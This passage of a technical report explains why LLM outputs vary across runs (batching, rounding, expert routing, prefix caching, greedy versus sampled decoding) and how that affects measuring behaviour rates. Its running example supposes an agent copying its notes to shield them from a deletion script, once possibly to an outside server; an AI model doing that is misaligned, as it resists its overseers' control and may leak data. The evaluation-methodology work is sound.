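| Batch invariance | The number and content of the other requests | No |
| Agreement across machines | GPU type, number of GPUs, software version | No |

Run-to-run determinism is little use to someone who cannot repeat the whole batch. The backup team could use it on its own machine by sending one request at a time, or by sending the same 100 requests in the same batches. On a shared server, the team would need batch invariance. A second team with different GPUs would need agreement across machines to reproduce the backup team's runs token for token.

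### GPUs and experts

Large models often do not fit on one GPU, and the number of GPUs used affects how sums are computed. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every sum, and a communication step called all-reduce adds the parts together. Changing from two GPUs to four regroups the sum. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order of addition can vary even with a fixed number of GPUs, because a common method passes partial results around a ring and adds them in an order that depends on a request's place in the batch. With two GPUs, there is only one addition to make, and swapping two numbers never changes their sum, even in floating point. That is why the first deterministic mode in SGLang worked on one or two GPUs before it worked on more.

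Mixture-of-experts models have a further weak point. These models contain many subnetworks, or experts, and send each token through only a few. As *Variational Routing* (2026) sets out, a router computes a score for every expert, softmax turns the scores into probabilities *p*, and the software keeps the *k* highest. The output is

y = Σᵢ zᵢ pᵢ Eᵢ(u)

where *u* represents the token, *E*ᵢ is expert *i*, and *z*ᵢ is 1 for the chosen experts and 0 for the rest. This makes the output jump when the choice changes. If two experts are almost tied for the last place, a rounding error can swap them, and the token then passes through a different subnetwork. A difference in the last digit of a score can become a much larger difference in the layer's output.

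In some designs, the other requests in a batch can affect a result even with exact arithmetic. Under "expert choice" routing, each expert picks the tokens with the highest scores for it, so tokens compete for places and some get none. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) gives this as one reason for using "token choice" instead, in which each token picks its experts. Similarly, some systems that use 8-bit number formats set a single scale for a whole batch of intermediate values, so one request with unusually large values changes the rounding for every request in the batch.

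### How much the output changes

Yuan and colleagues made the broadest comparison of hardware settings. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding, in all twelve combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts (2 or 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32). The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems, across the twelve configurations.

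| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives small differences more chances to affect the answer. The largest figure amounts to fewer than three answers out of 30. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, no model's accuracy varied by more than 1.6 points. The wording of the replies varied far more than the scores. For the first model in the table, over 90 percent of the MATH500 replies diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

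Xin and colleagues changed only the load on the server. They gave two models the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school-level math questions, with 8 problems in progress at a time, then 64, then all at once. With SGLang's ordinary settings, Qwen3-30B-A3B's text differed across loads on 790 problems, but its final answer differed on only 33. Llama-3.1-70B's text differed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16. The Qwen model uses experts and the Llama model does not, so the result is consistent with routing adding variation, but the models differ in too many other ways to settle it. A backup is more like a final answer than a particular wording, so a count of backups should vary less than the text around them.

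A small change in the logits changes a greedy choice only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent in one configuration, while "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent in another. Such near-ties are uncommon. *MarginGate* (2026) found that batching changed the chosen token on only 0.3 to 1.3 percent of generation steps across five models. However, a single changed token is enough to make the rest of the text different.

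### Above temperature 0

The backup team samples at a temperature of 1, where near-ties have no special importance and shifts in probability have a gradual effect. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these shifts. They put each of ten test questions into batches with 1 to 15 other questions, and ran each set-up 50 times in BF16 with four models on four types of chip. They compared token probabilities only up to the point where the texts diverged, so every comparison used the same preceding text.

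About 90 percent of the probabilities for the ten most likely tokens at each step varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 points. But most of these probabilities were close to 0. Those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more, and by similar amounts for all the models and chips.

The softmax function explains this pattern. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their logits changes a token's probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that change. This factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. So a rounding error of a given size changes the probabilities most at steps where the two tokens are about equally likely.

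The effect on the backups can be estimated from the "know" and "have" example, where the gap between the two logits changed by about 0.12. Suppose, as before, that a single token decides whether the model makes a backup, and that rounding shifts the gap by 0.1. The probability then rises from 0.37 to 0.39 or falls to 0.35. If the shift varies at random from run to run, the gains and losses roughly cancel, and the expected count stays near 37. If every run has the same shift, perhaps because the whole experiment ran on one type of GPU, the expected count moves by about 2. Rounding of this size would be a poor explanation for a gap of 11 between two teams. By chance alone, the count from 100 runs has a standard deviation of almost 5.

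The effect grows at lower temperatures, because dividing the logits by a smaller number makes their errors larger. At a temperature of 0.5, the same shift of 0.1 can raise the backup probability from 0.26 to 0.30. Fu and colleagues measured probabilities only at a temperature of 1 and on models small enough for a single GPU, so larger systems may show larger shifts.

Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. They compared average accuracy across six combinations of batch size and GPU count, and concluded that low precision adds variance, so researchers need more runs to average it out. Their data support a weaker claim. On AIME'24 with 16 runs per problem, the first DeepSeek model's accuracy had a standard deviation across configurations of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, it was 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32, so the more precise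 format varied more. Ordinary sampling could produce differences of about this size.

In the same test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a standard deviation of exactly 0 in FP32, as it would if every configuration had reproduced the same sampled answers. This suggests that rounding mostly affects sampled runs the way a change of seed would. Once rounding changes a token, the rest of the run is a new sample from nearly the same distribution. This changes which of the team's runs contain a backup more than it changes how many do.

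### What identical results cost

The simplest remedy is to process one request at a time, or always to use the same batches. This is practical for a small experiment on a private machine but wastes most of a GPU's capacity. Running everything in FP32 reduces differences between batches and between GPUs, but according to Yuan and colleagues, it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of replies diverged. Neither FP32 nor LayerCast guarantees identical results.

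Batch-invariant kernels compute identical requests identically on a given machine, because they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. For attention, they split the text into parts of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of parts. A text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232, however busy the GPU is. These kernels are slower because one method has to serve both small and large batches. Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the one in the Feynman experiment. A thousand short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel.

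A deterministic mode can also slow down users who do not need it. Gond and colleagues had SGLang generate text for 11 requests at once, at a total of 931 tokens per second. When a single request required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, leaves the fast kernels in place and checks the results:

1. The server generates a short stretch of text in the ordinary way, in whatever batch is convenient.
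2. It runs the same tokens through the model again in a pass of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, adds the next token from the checking pass, and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the stored attention data with the data from the checking pass and carries on from there.

Checking tokens is faster than generating them because the model can process many known tokens in parallel. The server had to regenerate about 7 percent of its tokens when it checked 32-token stretches and 46 percent when it checked 256-token stretches, so LLM-42 checks short stretches from several requests together. In the test with 11 requests, it generated 911 tokens per second. *MarginGate* reduces the work further by checking only when a token's lead over the next candidate is small, which happened on 15 to 19 percent of steps for two models.

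Two other systems control what the kernels receive. Zhao and colleagues' CoRun processes each prompt separately and then pads every generation batch to the same size, so its kernels need only be position-invariant. Detent keeps several fast kernels but fixes the values that would otherwise make the server switch between them. The table lists reported overheads, but the tests used different models, machines and loads, so only the rows from Xin and colleagues are directly comparable with each other.

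| System | Reported by | Time compared with standard software |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab | 1.6 times |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | LMSYS | 1.34 times on average |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2026 | Xin and colleagues | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 2026 | Xin and colleagues | 2.83 to 10.3 times |
| CoRun, one generation step | Zhao and colleagues | 1.7 times |
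| Detent | Xin and colleagues | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

The worst figures for the two built-in modes come from servers that were receiving requests faster than the software could handle them. A team that needs 100 runs can easily wait twice as long for them, but the same slowdown would be very expensive for a company with millions of users.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can easily switch on either built-in mode. vLLM still describes its version as a beta, but lists dozens of tested models, including large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. Neither mode makes results agree across different machines. Zhao et al. and Xin et al. likewise limit their guarantees to one combination of hardware, software version and number of GPUs. A researcher who uses a commercial API usually cannot control the batch.

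Sampling needs its own fix, because the standard random functions can give a request different random numbers when the batch changes. SGLang computes a random number for each candidate token from the request's seed, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers have the right distribution, this is equivalent to drawing from the softmax probabilities. But Xin and colleagues found that seeded replies in the deterministic mode still changed whenever another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

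Batching may therefore be one reason Kozachek and Srivastava got different results when they reused their seeds. But losing control of the seeds has the same effect as drawing new ones, which is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Deterministic serving can also make counts of recurring behaviour misleading. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode uses a seed of 42 unless a request specifies another. If the backup team turned on this mode and sent its prompt 100 times without setting seeds, it would get the same run 100 times and count either 0 or 100 backups.

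## How one changed token leads to different conduct

A rounding error that changes a token may affect only the wording, or it may lead an agent to run a different command and finish with a different result.

### When a rounding error changes a token

Under greedy decoding, a rounding error matters only if it is larger than the gap between the top two logits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measure this gap, *g*, when a request runs alone and again when it runs in a batch. The error is the difference:

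δ = g(batch) − g(alone)

If the gap between the top two tokens is 0.06 when the request runs alone, a δ of −0.05 leaves the leading token ahead by 0.01, and the text stays the same. A δ of −0.07 puts the runner-up ahead by 0.01 and changes the token.

In one test of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16, increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 changed 62 of 32,640 tokens. All 62 had a gap below 0.05, and only 4.3 percent of the tokens had a gap that small. In a later test in BF16, which rounds more coarsely, tokens changed at gaps of up to 0.5.

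When the software samples with a fixed seed, rounding can change the selected token only if the random draw falls close to the boundary between two tokens. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support example, the boundary between looking up the order and escalating the case is at 0.637. If rounding moves it to 0.635, a draw of 0.636 selects a different token.

The chance that the token changes equals the distance the boundary moves. If rounding raises the probability of a backup from 0.37 to 0.39, as in the earlier estimate, about 2 percent of seeds will give a different token. Greedy decoding would still pick the same token at this step, because the gap is about 0.53 logits and the error is only about 0.1. Rounding can therefore change the token at more steps under sampling than under greedy decoding, though the risk at each step is small.

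### How small chances add up

If every token has the same chance *q* of changing, the chance that a reply of *n* tokens differs somewhere is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.001, this is about 10 percent for a reply of 100 tokens, 63 percent for 1,000 tokens and over 99 percent for 5,000.

Data from Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty can be used to check the formula. A fine-tuned version of their small model answered 256 GSM8K questions, averaging 119 tokens per answer, and they found 197 flips in about 30,000 tokens. At that rate, the formula predicts that 54 percent of the answers will diverge, and 53.8 percent did.

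The match is this close partly by luck, since the formula assumes that flips are independent and equally likely at every token. For any one prompt, the near-ties occur at particular tokens. The replies about Richard Feynman, for example, all split at the same token. The rate also depends on the dimensions of the test. With 384-token texts in BF16, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap at about 54 percent of steps, but with 512-token texts, no batch size tested changed it.

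### Training a model to widen the gap

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to make flips rarer by training the model to prefer its top token more strongly. They added a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × max(0, m − g)

The penalty has weight λ and applies only when the gap *g* is smaller than a target *m*. They set *m* to twice the 99.9th percentile of the errors they had measured.

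Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the penalty cut flips from 197 to 128 and the share of diverging answers from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. It also lowered accuracy on the full GSM8K test from 35.9 to 33.1 percent. The remaining flips occurred at the same median gap as before, 0.125, because training made near-ties rarer but did not reduce the size of the rounding errors. A model trained on math problems showed no benefit on programming problems, and all the trained models had fewer than 0.5 billion parameters.

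The training could also change the backup rate that the team wants to measure, because at a temperature of 1, a wider gap makes the top token more likely.

### Forking tokens

A changed token need not change the result. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for "forking tokens", single tokens whose replacement by a plausible alternative leads to a very different outcome. They tested GPT-3.5 on 30 examples from each of seven tasks, in four steps:

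1. Generate one reply, the base path.
2. At each token of that reply, list the alternatives with a probability of at least 5 percent, up to a maximum of ten.
3. Restart the model from each alternative 30 times and record the final answers.
4. Weight the answers by their probabilities, to estimate how likely each answer is at that point in the reply.

Over the course of a reply, these estimates often stay level and then jump. In one question about an actress, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token. After that, it nearly always answered Mia Sara. In a physics question, the jump came at the first digit of the answer. The digit 9 had a probability of 54 percent and led to a wrong answer of 9.8, while 8 had a probability of 29 percent. The model had calculated 8.9 in the previous sentence. The gap between the two digits is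 about 0.62 logits, so rounding would rarely reverse a greedy choice, but sampling at a temperature of 1 would often pick 8.

Some of the tokens that changed the answer looked trivial. In one math problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. At least one abrupt change occurred in 63 percent of examples for a task about joining the last letters of names, 27 percent for GSM8K, and none for a coin-flip puzzle.

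GPT-3.5 is an old model, and 30 restarts per alternative leave a lot of noise. However, *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that the curves become smoother with more restarts while the jumps at the forking points remain, which would not happen if the jumps were sampling noise.

Restarting a model thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so other researchers look for forks where the model is uncertain about the next token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that models are almost certain of about half the tokens in their written reasoning, and calls the minority with the highest uncertainty "forking tokens". But uncertainty poorly predicts whether a token will change what follows. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is uncertain whether to write "company" or "company's", which mean nearly the same. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through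 Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10 percent of high-uncertainty tokens have a role in planning the solution.

In the backup experiment, suppose that two tokens are equally likely, and that the chance of a backup is 0.60 after one and 0.14 after the other. This token is a fork, and the average chance of a backup is 0.37. If the chance is 0.37 after both, the token is not a fork, and swapping it has no effect on the backup rate. Swapping it can still change the result of a particular run, because the rest of the run is sampled again, and two independent samples with a 0.37 chance of a backup disagree 47 percent of the time. A run that changes from backup to no backup is therefore weak evidence that the changed token mattered.

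### How an agent loop spreads a difference

An agent's text has effects outside the text. Hydari and Iqbal describe its work as a loop:

state → output → action → observation → next state

The state includes the conversation, the agent's notes and the files. The model writes an output, software reads an action from it, and the environment returns an observation, which becomes part of the next state. A trajectory is the sequence of outputs, actions and observations in one run.

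One changed token could affect a backup as follows:

1. **Token:** In one run, the model writes that it will list "all" folders, and in another that it will list "the" folder for the task.
2. **Tool call:** The first run lists every folder and the second lists one.
3. **Observation:** Only the first listing includes a script that deletes old notes.
4. **Next context:** The first run continues from a text that mentions the script, which may make a backup much more likely.

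If the two listings had been the same, the contexts would have differed by only a few words, and the difference might not have grown.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a case from 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 0 began with the same 93 tokens. The first continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

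This one selected pair does not prove that the change of phrase decided the result. To test that, the researchers would need to restart many runs from each version of the 94th token and compare the success rates, as Bigelow and colleagues did with final answers.

In the larger data set, runs usually diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at a temperature of 1 and token 56 at 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at a temperature of 0.6 and token 32 at 0. Most of each run, including most of its tool calls, came after that point.

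In Mehta's experiments with question-answering agents, differences in actions also grew quickly for some models. Pairs of Llama runs agreed on their actions 38 percent of the time at the first step and 13 percent at the third. Claude's runs still agreed 74 percent of the time at the second step.

### Prefix caching

At every step, an agent sends the model the entire conversation again with the latest observation added. For each token, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which attention uses to relate later tokens to it. *SwiftCache* (2026) explains that servers store these numbers while they generate a reply and can keep them for later requests that begin with the same text. This reuse across requests, called prefix caching, means the server doesn't have to process the same long conversation again at each step.

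In exact arithmetic, the stored numbers would equal the recomputed ones. In practice they can differ, because the server computed many of the stored numbers one token at a time while generating text, whereas a recomputation handles many tokens together and may add in a different order. *Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) measures how much this affects agents. The study used 80 multi-step tasks from a tool-use benchmark, with about ten requests per task. It sent requests one at a time with greedy decoding and a fixed seed, so neither batching nor sampling could cause a difference.

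Patodiya ran the tasks twice with caching off and twice with it on, in ten combinations of model, number format and serving software. With caching off, all 800 pairs of repeated runs were identical, including the reported token probabilities. Turning caching on changed between 36.2 and 91.2 percent of the trajectories, depending on the combination.

The clearest comparison uses one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with its weights stored at four levels of precision. Storing weights in fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory. The main experiment ran the tasks in one order, and a follow-up averaged results over ten random orders.

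| Weights | Trajectories changed, main experiment | Trajectories changed, follow-up | Median change in the gap (logits) | Tokens with a gap below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 36.2% | 37.4% | 0.028 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit | 61.3% | 59.5% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 4-bit | 75.0% | 82.5% | 0.16 | 0.6% |
| 3-bit | 77.5% | 77.1% | 0.14 | 0.6% |

Near-ties were about as common at every precision, but caching changed the gap by much more when the weights were quantized. To find out why, Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit file, which kept their rounded values but made the server use its 16-bit arithmetic. Caching then changed only 33.4 percent of trajectories. Most of the extra divergence therefore came from how llama.cpp computes with quantized weights, and other software may behave differently.

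Repeating the same tasks with caching on throughout still changed 8.8 to 77.5 percent of trajectories. The llama.cpp software has a second cache that stores whole conversations, so the second pass started with data left over from the first. In a direct comparison at 4-bit precision, 31 of 80 trajectories changed with this second cache on and only one changed with it off. When Patodiya restored the cache to the same state before each request, the results repeated exactly. The output depends on both the request and what the server has stored, but a user normally sees only the request. Earlier runs can therefore affect some of the rounding errors in a fresh instance, even when it contains none of their text.

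At 16-bit precision, caching changed 3.5 percent of the model's answers to single GSM8K questions, compared with 37.4 percent of its multi-step trajectories. Patodiya suggests that one changed token affects the remaining steps. This can explain how far two trajectories diverge, but a trajectory counts as changed once a single token differs, so the share that change depends more on the number of chances for a token to differ. If each of ten requests had a 3.5 percent chance of changing, about 30 percent of trajectories would change. At 4-bit precision, the same calculation gives over 99 percent, but the observed share was 82.5 percent. The mismatch is probably because math answers and tool calls differ in length and difficulty.

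The agents solved too few of the multi-step tasks to show whether caching affects success, so the evidence on accuracy comes from the math questions. Across 1,300 comparisons, caching turned 13 wrong answers into right ones and 7 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain of 0.46 percentage points had a 95 percent interval of −0.15 to 1.15, which is compatible with no effect.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern with three models on 1,000 GSM8K questions. Caching changed the text of 34 to 47 percent of answers, depending on the model, but only 1.1 to 2.0 percent went from right to wrong. About as many, or slightly more, went from wrong to right.

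### Wording, actions and aims

In the GSM8K results, wording could vary while answers stayed the same, and something similar is true of agents' actions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models ten times each on 19 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and searching email, at a temperature of 1. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to those tools, such as a date or a search phrase, scored 0.69. Fewer than 5 percent of the final replies matched word for word, even when the runs used the same tools in the same order.

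Tasks with more consistent tool sequences had a higher success rate, 90.2 percent compared with 61.2 percent. Consistency in the arguments had no clear relation to success. Yagubyan calls variation in the arguments benign, which is reasonable when the question is whether an agent finished its task. Calling it benign would be a mistake in the backup experiment, where changing only an argument of the copy command might send the notes to an outside server instead of the next folder.

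An agent can also reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure the consistency of outcomes separately from that of trajectories. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency *p*, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when it always or never succeeds and 0 when it succeeds half the time. A backup rate of 0.37 would score only 0.07. A model that made a backup in every run would score 1, even if it used a different sequence of commands each time. Rabanser and colleagues compare trajectories by how often each type of action appears and by the order of the actions.

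Two runs can differ in wording but produce the same command, or produce different commands that serve the same aim. Matching commands don't show that the aims match, because one command can serve several aims.

| What differs | First run | Second run | What is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I'll save a copy first" | "Backing this up before I start" | The copy command |
| Action | Copies the notes to another folder | Pastes the notes into a new file | The aim of keeping the notes |
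| Aim | Copies the notes to protect them from deletion | Copies the notes out of habit before editing them | The copy command |

In Mehta's results, agreement between runs on their first two actions poorly predicted whether the agents' most common final answer was correct. It scored between 0.49 and 0.60 for the four models, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the backup experiment, a single token can give two runs different outcomes even when the model is trying to do the same thing in both. If the model mistypes a folder name in one run and its copy command fails, the team records no backup, although the model was trying to make one.

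## What greedy decoding hides

Apart from rounding effects, every run at temperature 0 produces the same text. That text is only one of the replies the model could give, and it can leave out something the model usually does or include something it rarely does.

### A single path

When a choice between two tokens decides whether the model backs up its notes, sampling at a temperature of 1 gives about 37 backups in 100 runs, and greedy decoding gives none. A team that saw only the greedy runs could easily misread them, because 100 greedy runs are closer to one observation copied 100 times than to 100 independent samples. Finding no backups in 100 independent samples would put the backup rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but that calculation doesn't apply to the greedy runs.

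Greedy decoding can also miss what a model does most of the time. Suppose the reply can begin with three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1. After A, the model does its task without making a backup. B and C begin two different ways of making one, so 60 percent of runs sampled at that temperature contain a backup. Greedy decoding never shows a backup because it always picks A, the most likely single token. Lowering the temperature reduces the backup rate to 54 percent at 0.5 and 21 percent at 0.1.

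*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, does not guarantee the most probable reply. Suppose the most probable continuation has a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. The greedy reply, which starts with A, then has a probability of 0.40 × 0.5, or 0.20, while the reply that starts with B has a probability of 0.35 × 0.9, or 0.315. Any particular long reply is extremely improbable. Even if every token in a 500-token greedy reply had a probability of 0.95, sampling would produce that exact reply about 7 times in a trillion.

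Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation avoids this problem. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that drawing tokens one at a time is equivalent to drawing a whole reply from the model's distribution over replies. The share of runs with a backup therefore estimates the probability of a backup, however many wordings lead to one.

### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

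Researchers sometimes lower the temperature to get more precise scores. Miller (2024) advises against this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, unless they are studying the lower temperature itself. He divides the variance of a score into two parts. One comes from the questions, since a model is more likely to answer some correctly than others. The other comes from sampling, since a model with a 70 percent chance of answering a question correctly will sometimes get it wrong. Researchers can shrink the second part by sampling more answers to each question, but they cannot shrink the first for a given number of questions.

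Miller's first example is a test of true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token. At a temperature of 1, its chance of answering correctly is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 across the questions, which gives a variance of 1/12. At a temperature of 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. Half the questions then score 1 and half score 0, which removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions to 1/4.

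In the second example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from 1/3 to 1, with a mean of 2/3. A quarter of that range lies below 1/2, so greedy decoding gets a quarter of the questions wrong. This raises the mean score to 3/4 and increases the variance between questions about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

The table sets out both examples, along with the total variance when the model answers each question once.

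| | First example, T = 1 | First example, T = 0 | Second example, T = 1 | Second example, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Variance between questions | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/27 | 3/16 |
| Variance from sampling one answer | 1/6 | 0 | 5/27 | 0 |
| Total | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/9 | 3/16 |

In the first example, the total variance with one answer per question is 1/4 whether the team samples or decodes greedily, so a test of 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Sampling many answers to each question would reduce the standard error to 2.9 points, while repeating the greedy run would leave it at 5. In the second example, greedy decoding reduces the total variance slightly but biases the score. If 100 office prompts had backup rates spread in this way, the true average would be 67 percent, but greedy decoding would give about 75 percent however often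 the team repeated the runs.

The two examples are easy to confuse. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites them as a single case in which the variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4 and the mean moves from 2/3 to 3/4, but the mean doesn't move in the first example.

How much this matters depends on how close the model's chance on each question is to 0 or 100 percent. If every chance is either 2 or 98 percent, rounding to 0 or 100 changes little. The bias can also be worse than in Miller's examples. With only two possible answers, greedy decoding picks the more common one, but in the example with A, B and C it picks the less common behaviour.

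### Variation that remains at temperature 0

Greedy runs on an ordinary server still differ a little because of rounding. These differences are a poor sample of the model's behaviour, because they arise only where the most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

*Feedback Shortcut* (2026) tests a faster but approximate way of generating text. Near-ties made up less than 2 percent of the positions before its greedy outputs first diverged. Repeated greedy runs therefore give almost no information about the other positions, including those where sampling would often take a different token. The choice that decides what happens to the backup comes at one of these positions, so the greedy count would stay at 0.

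Even at a near-tie, how often greedy decoding picks each token depends more on the server's workload than on the model's probabilities. In the test by Thinking Machines Lab, the greedy replies split 992 to 8 between two names for Richard Feynman's birthplace. If the two names' probabilities were close enough for rounding to swap their order, sampling at a temperature of 1 would have chosen them about equally often. The greedy split depended on how the server's batches affected the rounding, so it could have been quite different at a busier or quieter time.

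The amount of variation that remains under greedy decoding also differs between models on the same software. *The Instability of Safety* compared five greedy replies to each of its 876 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave five byte-identical replies to 73.4 percent of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6 percent.

Some apparent changes in behaviour came from the scoring. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. It ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes labelled identical texts differently. This happened for 9 of the 154 requests on which Qwen's five replies matched exactly, and for 1 of the 643 on which Llama's did. A team that uses a model to decide what counts as a backup could see its count change between greedy runs for the same reason.

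Broadwater (2026) nevertheless treats greedy reruns as independent trials in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. His plan for comparing models calls for 100 runs of each prompt at a temperature of 0, where each new run adds the least information, but only 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. If a prompt has one stable greedy reply, the other 99 runs only repeat the first, and a confidence interval based on 100 trials would be far too narrow.

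### Background temperature

Messina and Scotta (2026) propose a measure of this leftover variation in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*. They compare a real server at a nominal temperature of 0 with an ideal system that has no numerical noise, and ask what temperature the ideal system would need in order to vary as much. The background temperature is the average of that equivalent temperature over the server's operating conditions:

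T_bg = E[Tₙ(I)]

Here *I* stands for the conditions, such as batch size, hardware and load, Tₙ(I) is the equivalent temperature under those conditions, and E means the average. No ideal system exists, so Messina and Scotta use a small model on a stable local set-up as a reference. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the reference model 32 times on each of 200 questions, at many temperatures from 0 upwards, and stop each answer at 32 tokens.
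2. For each question and temperature, record the largest share of answers that are identical.
3. Run the commercial model 100 times on each question at a temperature of 0, and record the same share.
4. Find the temperature at which the reference model's shares are distributed most like the commercial model's.

They measure the match with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. They repeat the procedure with a second reference model and average the two estimates. Of the four commercial models, only gpt-4.1-nano answered all 200 questions, and the other three answered 30.

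| Model | Estimate with SmolLM3-3B | Estimate with Llama-3.2-3B | Background temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| grok-3-mini | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These pilot estimates depend heavily on the reference model. For gpt-4.1-nano, one reference gave twice the estimate of the other. The estimates also depend on the 32-token limit. The Feynman replies were identical for their first 102 tokens, so the same test on that prompt would have estimated a background temperature of 0 for a server that produced 80 different texts. The zero for claude-sonnet-4 therefore applies only to short answers to those 30 questions.

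The team also can't use a background temperature in place of a sampling temperature to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. At a sampling temperature of 0.075, the odds rule gives fewer than one backup in 1,000 runs, compared with 37 in 100 at a temperature of 1. Variation from rounding doesn't follow that rule, because runs in similar batches may share the same error, while sampling makes a fresh draw each time. Background temperature is more useful for comparing servers, or for checking whether a change to one has made it more stable.

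### Greedy and sampled runs compared

Safety experiments show that greedy decoding can give a reasonable average while misrepresenting individual prompts. In a first round of tests, Broadwater ran the small model Gemma-3N-E4B many times on a set of safety prompts. The model failed in about 5.5 percent of runs at a temperature of 0, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1. A greedy test would have understated the failure rate at a temperature of 1 by about 2 points.

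*The Instability of Safety* reports that the label changed at least once across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed for 18 to 28 percent of the harmful requests, depending on the model. At a temperature of 0, changing only the seed altered the label for 7.8 percent of requests on average, compared with 19.4 percent at a temperature of 1. One request for a copyrighted passage led to 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 cases of full compliance. A single greedy run would have produced only one of these outcomes, without showing that the other two were possible.

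The same study recommends a single run per prompt at a temperature of 0, because one greedy run of Llama matched the majority label of five greedy runs on 98.7 percent of requests, compared with 90.3 percent at a temperature of 1. But the 98.7 percent figure measures only how well greedy runs agree with one another. In the backup example, greedy runs would always agree and still miss 37 percent of what the model does.

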